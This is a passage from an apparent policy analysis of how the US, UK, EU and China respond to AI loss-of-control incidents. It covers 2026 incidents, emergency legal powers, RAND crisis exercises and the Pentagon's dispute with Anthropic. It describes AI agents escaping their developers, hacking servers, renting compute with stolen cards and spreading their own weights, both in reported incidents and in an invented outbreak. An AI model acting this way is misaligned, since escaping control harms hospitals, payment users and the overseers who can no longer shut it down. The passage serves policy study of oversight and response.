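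Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal had made a more moderate proposal in 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. As introduced, it would require developers to put advanced systems through an Energy Department testing program before releasing them, with heavy daily fines for those who refused. Authority over AI would thus go to the successor of the Atomic Energy Commission, which Congress created in 1946. The department inherited the commission's nuclear weapons laboratories and its combination of civilian leadership and classified work. Lieu's bill would rely on the Department of Homeland Security instead.

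Anthropic drafted its own bill and circulated it confidentially until *Politico* published it on October 16. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and model evaluators would not need a license. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main frontier AI bill already before Congress. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that Anthropic admitted was not precise enough and promised to rewrite. The court requirement protects against abuse of emergency powers, but it would be hard for the government to prove that a model that has not yet done anything poses an imminent risk.

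Legislators who spoke of a threat to survival did not propose putting intelligence agencies in charge. Sanders made the most alarming claim in Congress and proposed a new civilian department. Trump avoided such claims and gave the work to an intelligence director and a Pentagon official. If calling something a security threat were enough to move authority to security agencies, the reverse should have happened. A more likely explanation is that legislators can create new bodies, while a president who wants quick results turns to people who already work for him.

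### Britain and the European Union

Britain's AI Security Institute, a civilian body, handled its own incident. Its published report was unusually frank, although the institute was investigating itself.

The European Union had less need for a new reporting system because its 2024 AI Act already required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, a civilian body. The Commission was due to gain the power to fine those developers in August 2026. A voluntary code of practice from 2025, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, sets deadlines for the reports, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

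The European rule is binding but narrower than the American guidance, which has a good definition that nobody is required to use. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its harm, such as a death, a major disruption of infrastructure or a violation of fundamental rights, so it may miss early warnings. Twenty visa applications that nobody processed would probably not qualify, although they are clearly a control incident under the American definition.

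### Why the response was so limited

The simplest explanation is that the incidents did little damage. Nobody died, the agents stayed within reach of their developers or testers, and some of the incidents were closer to a nuisance than a disaster. The explanation is strengthened by the fact that it fits Washington, London and Brussels alike, since these governments differ in their politics and in their ties to the industry. But governments don't need actual damage to act. Reagan signed NSDD-145 after watching a film, and Trump's June order followed the announcement of a model that had attacked nobody. A more destructive outbreak would test this explanation, but researchers could also test it by comparing how officials respond to incidents of different sizes, now that companies are reporting more of them.

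Industry influence probably helped shape the American response. The companies responsible for the incidents signed an agreement to supervise themselves. Kupor, one of the task force's leaders, came from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI. The White House had shortened the review period in the June order before Trump signed it. None of this proves that the companies wrote the policy, since Trump had resisted calls for AI safety rules anyway, and Amodei, whose company had disclosed several of the incidents, wanted more than the accord. Drafts of the accord, with a record of who requested each change, would show how much the companies got beyond what Trump was already inclined to give.

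Fear of losing to China would lead to many of the same decisions as industry influence. Trump introduced the task force as a way to stay ahead, and nothing he did after July slows American development. However, the two explanations lead to different expectations about incident reporting. A duty to report, with fines, would hardly slow a company in a race with China, but it would expose the company to lawsuits and embarrassment. If Michael proposes such a duty and the White House drops it after companies complain, industry influence will be the better explanation. If the White House accepts the duty but still refuses anything that delays a training run, fear of losing to China will better explain its decisions.

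It is also possible that the audience did not accept the claim. The Politico poll on the risk to humanity suggests that the American public did not clearly reject it. But Trump was the enabling audience for any emergency measure, and he described AI as an opportunity larger than the Industrial Revolution. Inferring his disbelief from his inaction would repeat the circular reasoning that critics find in securitization studies. His statements are better evidence, because he made them for other purposes and was already opposing new safety rules before he signed the accord. They do not show why he held this view, though the companies or China could be the reason. Minutes and intelligence briefings from the summer would show whether anyone told him that rogue agents threatened the country's survival and how he replied, but they may stay secret for decades.

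Finally, five months may be too short a time for governments to adopt binding rules. Congress took almost a year after Hiroshima to pass the Atomic Energy Act, and Reagan signed his directive more than a year after seeing *WarGames*. The task force's deadline is in February 2027, only weeks after the new Congress convenes. If binding rules follow in the spring, the restraint of 2026 will look like ordinary delay. Lack of time cannot explain everything, though, because a president can sign an order in an afternoon, as Trump did on September 29 to change a word.

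The limited damage best explains why none of these governments used emergency powers, because it is the one circumstance they shared. It does not explain why the United States chose promises over law when the European Union already had a law. Trump's dislike of regulation and his wish to stay ahead of China seem to have mattered more to that choice than anything about the agents, though the industry surely encouraged him.

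### The five questions

| Question | The response to the 2026 incidents |
|---|---|
| Who called it a threat? | Members of Congress and many researchers, but not Trump |
| What did the speaker say needed protection? | The American homeland for Hawley's subcommittee and humanity for Sanders, while Trump spoke of American leadership in AI |
| Who accepted the claim? | Part of the public, but neither Trump nor Congress acted on a claim about survival |
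| What extraordinary measures followed? | None that any government has made public |
| Which body gained authority? | The director of national intelligence over American AI policy and a Pentagon official over incident reporting, while NIST, the NSA and CISA shared the work on guidance |

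## Who would hold authority in a larger outbreak

The agents in the 2026 incidents did little damage, and their developers or testers could switch them off. In a hypothetical larger outbreak, several thousand copies of an American company's AI agent are running on servers in a dozen countries. They rented some of the servers with stolen card details and hacked the rest. As they take over more machines, hospitals in four American states lose access to patient records, and card payments fail for hours at a time. The developer shuts down all of its own systems on the first day, but the copies keep running because they have the model's weights. Nobody knows whether a person released them or what they are trying to do.

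The outbreak is only an illustration, but the laws and agencies that would deal with it are real.

### The plan for cyber incidents

President Barack Obama's *Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (July 2016) divided the federal response to serious cyber incidents into three jobs. The FBI leads the investigation and the pursuit of whoever is responsible. The Department of Homeland Security helps victims protect and repair their systems, a job CISA now does. The director of national intelligence coordinates intelligence support. The agencies form a joint group for a serious incident, but each keeps its own powers and staff. President Trump's first administration used this arrangement in December 2020, after hackers entered government networks through software from SolarWinds.

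Obama's cyber incident plan would apply to the hypothetical outbreak from the first day. He defined a cyber incident as an event on or through a computer network that endangers computers or the information on them. The definition does not mention an attacker, and he listed malfunction and human error among the dangers. But he gave the FBI the lead because there is often at least a possibility that a foreign state is involved in a serious incident. He gave nobody the job of working out why an AI model is behaving as it is.

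The directive creates no new power to enter a stranger's computer. Companies that rent out servers can close the agents' accounts themselves. For hacked servers, the FBI can ask a judge for a warrant, and since December 2016 a single warrant has been able to cover damaged computers in five or more judicial districts. In 2021 the FBI used such a warrant to delete malicious code from hundreds of American email servers before it had notified all of the owners. The warrant must be part of a computer crime investigation, and a computer crime normally requires a human culprit. A judge would probably grant the warrant in the first days, when nobody could rule out a human attacker. The legal basis would weaken as investigators became more certain that no human was responsible.

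### What a president could add

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 lets a president declare a national emergency and use special powers in more than a hundred other laws, but the president has to name which ones. The Act does not define an emergency, so software with no human attacker behind it could qualify. A declaration lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Congress can end it sooner by passing a resolution, but the president can veto that, so opponents may need two-thirds of both houses to override the veto.

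The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is a worse fit. It lets a president who has declared an emergency block payments and freeze property in which foreigners have an interest, usually through the Treasury. The threat must come wholly or substantially from outside the United States. A president could point to the foreign servers, but the agents came from an American company. Sanctions also work by pressuring people or organizations with property, and an escaped agent is neither. The government could still use the law against a foreign hosting company that knowingly kept the agents running.

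The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government make companies accept its orders and fill them before other orders. It does not require an emergency or an attacker, and its definition of national defense includes protecting and restoring critical infrastructure. The government could use it to obtain computing power, replacement equipment for hospitals, or perhaps the services of the developer's engineers. It could not use the Act to seize hacked servers. In a 2012 executive order, Obama gave the commerce secretary the power to prioritize orders for most industrial goods and services. The secretary can use it after another department finds that a program serves national defense. Most of the Act's powers lapse unless Congress renews them.

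Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 contains the most drastic powers, and a president's ability to use them would depend heavily on how the outbreak was described. The U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications § 606* has separate rules for radio and wires. A president can close radio stations, or let a government department take them over, after proclaiming a disaster or "other national emergency". To do the same to facilities for wire communication, the president must proclaim "a state or threat of war involving the United States". The agents in the invented case run in data centers connected by cable, so the wire powers would be the useful ones, but the president could not use them if the outbreak were treated as a product failure.

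Even a threat of war might not give the president power over the internet, because lawyers disagree about whether section 706 covers it at all. Opderbeck, in *Does the Communications Act of 1934 contain a hidden Internet kill switch?*, argued that the Federal Communications Commission might have strengthened the case for such a power by claiming authority over the internet to make providers treat all traffic equally. A federal appeals court struck down the commission's latest such rules in January 2025, which weakens this argument.

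The wire powers have loose limits. They end six months after the threat of war does, or earlier if Congress decides, and the government must compensate owners. But JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) points out that the Communications Act does not define "war" or "national emergency", which leaves much to the president's judgment. President Woodrow Wilson used an earlier law to put radio stations under the Navy during the First World War. Under a standing order, the wire powers would now go first to the director of the White House science office, a civilian, so even an emergency power with "war" in its title does not necessarily go to a security agency.

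### Britain and the European Union

Britain's Civil Contingencies Act of 2004 fits the invented case better than any of the American laws. It defines an emergency partly by harm to human welfare, including disruption of health services, communications and the supply of money, so ministers would not have to call the outbreak an attack. They could make regulations, even to take property, if existing law was inadequate and the need was urgent. The regulations lapse after seven days unless both houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. The government did not use these powers even during the Covid pandemic. An intelligence agency would still be closely involved, because the National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency.

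In the European Union, the voluntary code of practice would give the developer two days to send the AI Office a first report on a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The AI Act counts such a disruption only if it is also irreversible, so a few hours of failed payments might not count, but serious harm to a patient would. The Commission can make a developer restrict or withdraw a model, but that would not stop copies that no longer need the developer. The AI Act does not give the Commission power to enter hacked servers, so national police and cyber agencies would have to deal with those copies.

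### The outbreak as a product failure

On the second day of the hypothetical outbreak, the homeland security secretary says, "A commercial AI product has failed and is damaging computers across the country. We are working with its manufacturer to remove it."

CISA is the public face of the response. It helps hospitals isolate infected machines and restore their records, while the FBI seeks warrants for hacked servers. CAISSI, the civilian institute formerly called CAISI, studies captured copies of the agents with the developer's engineers and publishes ways to recognize them. Officials keep the model's weights and any unpatched software flaws secret, but share most of what they learn about the agents' behavior. They can ask Chinese officials to shut down servers in China without accusing anyone. Victims sue the developer, and Congress asks why the developer's tests missed the problem.

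This response has serious weaknesses. The developer has much of the evidence and, because it expects lawsuits, a reason to share as little as possible. Owners of hacked servers abroad may not answer, and foreign police may take weeks to act. Civilian officials would probably ask US Cyber Command, the military's force for operations on computer networks, to disable some of those servers. That need not put the military in charge, as the American deployment to Liberia showed, but somebody at CISA or the White House would have to understand the operation well enough to direct it.

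### The outbreak as an attack on the nation

The facts are the same, but on the second day the president says: "Hostile AI agents are attacking the United States. They threaten our survival as a nation, and we will use every power we have to destroy them."

The president declares a national emergency. At this stage the president is both the securitizing actor and the enabling audience, because Congress does not have to agree first. The National Security Council takes over the main decisions. The FBI and CISA keep their formal jobs, but the NSA and Cyber Command lead the response in practice, because finding and destroying the agents abroad is now the priority. Describing the agents as "attacking" prompts people to ask who is behind them. If officials name China, the president can proclaim a threat of war and claim the powers over wire communications, but loses China's help with the servers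 on its territory.

Officials classify the operations abroad, the evidence about who released the agents, and most government reports on the agents' behavior. CAISSI still examines captured copies because the government needs people who understand AI models. But it works in classified settings and needs permission to warn a hospital about what it has found. Officials can postpone questions about the developer's testing until the attack is over, and the company's executives may prefer to appear as victims of a hostile force.

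Officials could not keep everything about an outbreak secret, because they can normally classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. The Atomic Energy Act made knowledge about nuclear bombs secret from the moment anyone produced it, but no law does this for knowledge about AI. A hospital or a private security company could therefore publish its own records of the agents' behavior unless a contract or a court order prevented it.

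Describing the outbreak as an attack also has advantages. It would probably bring money and staff faster, and would justify acting on foreign servers before their owners replied. If patients were dying because hospitals could not read their records, acting a few days sooner could matter more than giving the public a complete account.

### What the description would change

Much of the response would be the same in both versions because it would depend on law and past budgets rather than on the president's speech. The FBI and CISA would have the roles assigned to them by the 2016 directive. Cyber Command would probably act abroad because no civilian agency has comparable forces, and the NSA would contribute because it has the staff.

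A president can use the economic powers only if the threat has a foreign source, and the powers over wire communications only if there is a threat of war, so officials who want those powers have a reason to describe the outbreak in those terms. The description would have the most effect of its own on secrecy, relations with China, the developer's treatment and CAISSI's freedom to publish, because existing law lets officials decide most of these either way.

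Exercises run by the RAND Corporation, a policy research organization, provide some evidence about who would hold authority. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how four groups responded to the same simulated crisis in the spring and summer of 2025. Participants played senior members of the National Security Council. They first faced an unattributed cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading worldwide.

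Participants who suspected China of the attack considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese moves, for example around Taiwan. But if a rogue agent was responsible, they wanted China's help quickly in locking down networks, and they could hardly do both. They found some steps worth taking whatever the cause, such as strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that might be infected.

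The exercises show that beliefs about the culprit can matter more than the damage. They do not isolate the effect of how an event is described, because a Chinese attack and an escaped agent are different events. Participants were also encouraged to think in terms of security, since they all played national security officials. Analysts from RAND and other research organizations filled 33 of the 50 places, so the results are better evidence of what informed people would consider than of what a cabinet would do. A more direct test would give every group the same finding that no human was involved, describe the event as a product failure to half of the groups and as an attack to the rest, and compare whom they put in charge.

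### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

The US government has already used a security power against an AI developer, Anthropic. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the dispute. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and the Pentagon had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, because it thought Claude was unsafe for those uses.

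On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would let the Pentagon exclude it as a supplier, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat the company either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. Anthropic refused. On February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, saying the company's selfishness had put troops and national security at risk, and Hegseth told defense contractors to stop doing business with it. Hegseth formally designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws on March 3.

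The government's best argument was that the military has to know its software will work in a war. Anthropic trains limits into its models, and these had sometimes stopped government users from doing what they wanted. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed using Claude in a military operation then under way. The government also argued at first that Anthropic could access its models after the Pentagon had installed them, but it backed away from this claim in the California case.

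Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in separate courts. In the California case, Judge Rita Lin ruled on August 27 that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but she found no real basis for fearing sabotage and noted that officials had kept negotiating with Anthropic after calling it a risk. She also found that they had not shown an urgent need to act before the company could respond.

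The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* (2026) reports that the federal appeals court in Washington refused in April to pause the other designation while it considered the case. On September 25 the court upheld that designation, two to one. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions. He also found that the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond afterwards.

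The law in the Washington case concerns the risk that a person may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that this requires no bad intent. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant deliberate and deceptive subversion. CCIA, a technology trade group, warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority's reading could turn an openly negotiated contract limit into a security risk. The group has an interest in protecting suppliers, but Henderson made much the same point.

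The Washington judges also said they owed the Pentagon more deference because the case involved an assessment of national security. The security label clearly affected their decision, but Lin also acknowledged the need for deference and still ruled for Anthropic. Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear its case. Morse (2026) wrote on November 20, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that the court would probably agree to do so.

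The label also sounded broader than the legal measure behind it. Hegseth's announcement covered any business with Anthropic, even if unrelated to the military. But according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, government lawyers in the California case said the designation would not stop contractors from using Claude for other customers. A cautious contractor might still have stopped using Claude entirely.

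In this dispute, the Pentagon objected that Claude's developer kept too much control over the model, not that Claude had escaped control. In an outbreak, the developer would have too little control. The supply-chain law would do little against the hypothetical agents, because it lets officials exclude a supplier but not stop its software. Even the majority's broad reading of the law may not cover a company that merely lost control of its product, since that is different from manipulating it.

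The dispute matters more for incident reporting because Emil Michael, who is designing the government's reporting system, also negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon and wrote the four-page memorandum that justified the designation in the California case. A company that has seen a supplier labeled a security risk may hesitate to tell the same official that its agents have escaped.

### Plans for losing control

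Researchers began to plan for such emergencies before the 2026 incidents. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) drew on counterterrorism, computer security and pandemic planning to examine how well the federal government could detect and respond to threats from AI, including a loss of control. But most work still concerned prevention, and Gruetzemacher (2026) wrote in May that very little dealt with what to do once an AI system was operating outside human control. He proposed plans to contain and neutralize the system and to help infrastructure and institutions survive the damage.

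Some planners want to agree on how to rate an incident's seriousness before one happens. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) grades losses of control by severity and duration. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes five warning levels, from normal operation upward. Level 1 covers signs seen only in research or controlled tests, and Level 2 includes isolated incidents in systems already in use.

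Fixed levels would reduce, but not eliminate, officials' freedom to choose an alarming or reassuring description after an incident. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test, but they broke into a real company's systems, so an official could have argued for either level.

RAND's participants thought the United States had neither a plan nor the means to carry one out. They wanted a way to shut down particular vehicles, robots and infrastructure instead of everything at once, which would need the cooperation of the companies that make and run them. They also wanted backup systems, secure communications, people who could analyze an unfamiliar AI model within days, and a private channel to China set up beforehand. Many noted that most AI experts work for private companies, so the government might have to partner with them.

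Smith and colleagues list seven capabilities and five sets of plans that participants wanted, but none covers which agency should lead or how emergency powers should end. Participants in two exercises did worry about how shutdown switches would affect civil rights. The omission is understandable in a two-hour exercise about a catastrophe, but a government that built only the items on the list would have the means to carry out large shutdowns before it had decided who could order them.

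Vermeer, who helped run the exercises, later examined three last resorts that the United States might use alone against a rogue AI that had spread around the world: a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere to disable electronics, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialized AI tools to fight the rogue AI. In the invented case, either of the first two would probably harm hospitals and payments far more than the agents had. The AI tools would be more proportionate, but whoever ran them would release more software onto other people's computers.

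Chinese planners treat the problem more as a disaster. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), China classes AI security incidents alongside natural and national disasters, and in September 2025 a national standards committee issued a guide to emergencies involving generative AI services. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act allows a similar approach. Treating an outbreak as a disaster can help a government justify urgent measures without naming an enemy, which is useful when there is no human attacker. This approach does not guarantee openness, since governments can conceal disasters too.

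Time limits are the simplest safeguard. In 2020 Representative Anna Eshoo proposed one for section 706 in the *Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act*, which did not become law. A shutdown would have ended after 48 hours unless congressional leaders agreed to extend it. The government would have had to compensate providers and their customers, and Congress's auditors would have reported on every order. Two days would not be enough for the invented outbreak, but leaders who saw the evidence could extend the order. In contrast, the supply-chain law lets officials delay notice to a company in an urgent case until it is "practicable", which leaves them to decide when the urgency is over.

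Civilian leadership is harder to secure in advance. A president could name CISA as the lead agency for an outbreak and require CAISI to take part in every decision that depends on how the agents behave. Both agencies would need enough staff to work around the clock and direct access to the developers. Otherwise they would depend on the NSA's analysis, as NIST did in the 1990s. A larger civilian staff would also make secrecy less necessary, because people outside the intelligence agencies could check the evidence and explain it to hospitals and banks.

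Disclosure rules could set a different deadline for each kind of information. They could require officials to publish the signs of an infected server immediately, release details of a software flaw once it is fixed, and give Congress a full account by a set date. Some secrets would still leak or stay hidden too long, but officials would have to justify each delay instead of classifying the whole subject.

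*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) surveyed 24 American specialists on 11 kinds of legal and policy measures against catastrophic harm from AI, and found limited optimism that they would work. The survey was conducted in January and February 2025, before any of the incidents, so those specialists might now think differently about what is feasible. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers take on part of the burden by building security into their systems from the start.

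### The five questions

| Question | Invented outbreak as a product failure | Invented outbreak as an attack | The Pentagon and Anthropic (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who called it a threat? | The homeland security secretary, without a claim about survival | The president | Trump and Hegseth |
| What did the speaker say needed protection? | Computer users, hospitals and payments | The United States | American troops and national security |
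| Who accepted the claim? | There was no such claim to accept | The president, with Congress able to object later | One court upheld a designation, and another rejected the reasons for a second |
| What extraordinary measures followed? | None, if ordinary warrants were enough | A national emergency, wide secrecy and perhaps control of communications | Exclusion of an American supplier without prior notice, and an order to all agencies to stop using its products |
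| Which body gained authority? | CISA and the FBI, with CAISSI advising in public | The National Security Council, the NSA and Cyber Command, with CAISSI advising in secret | The Pentagon, over which AI developers its contractors may use for its work |
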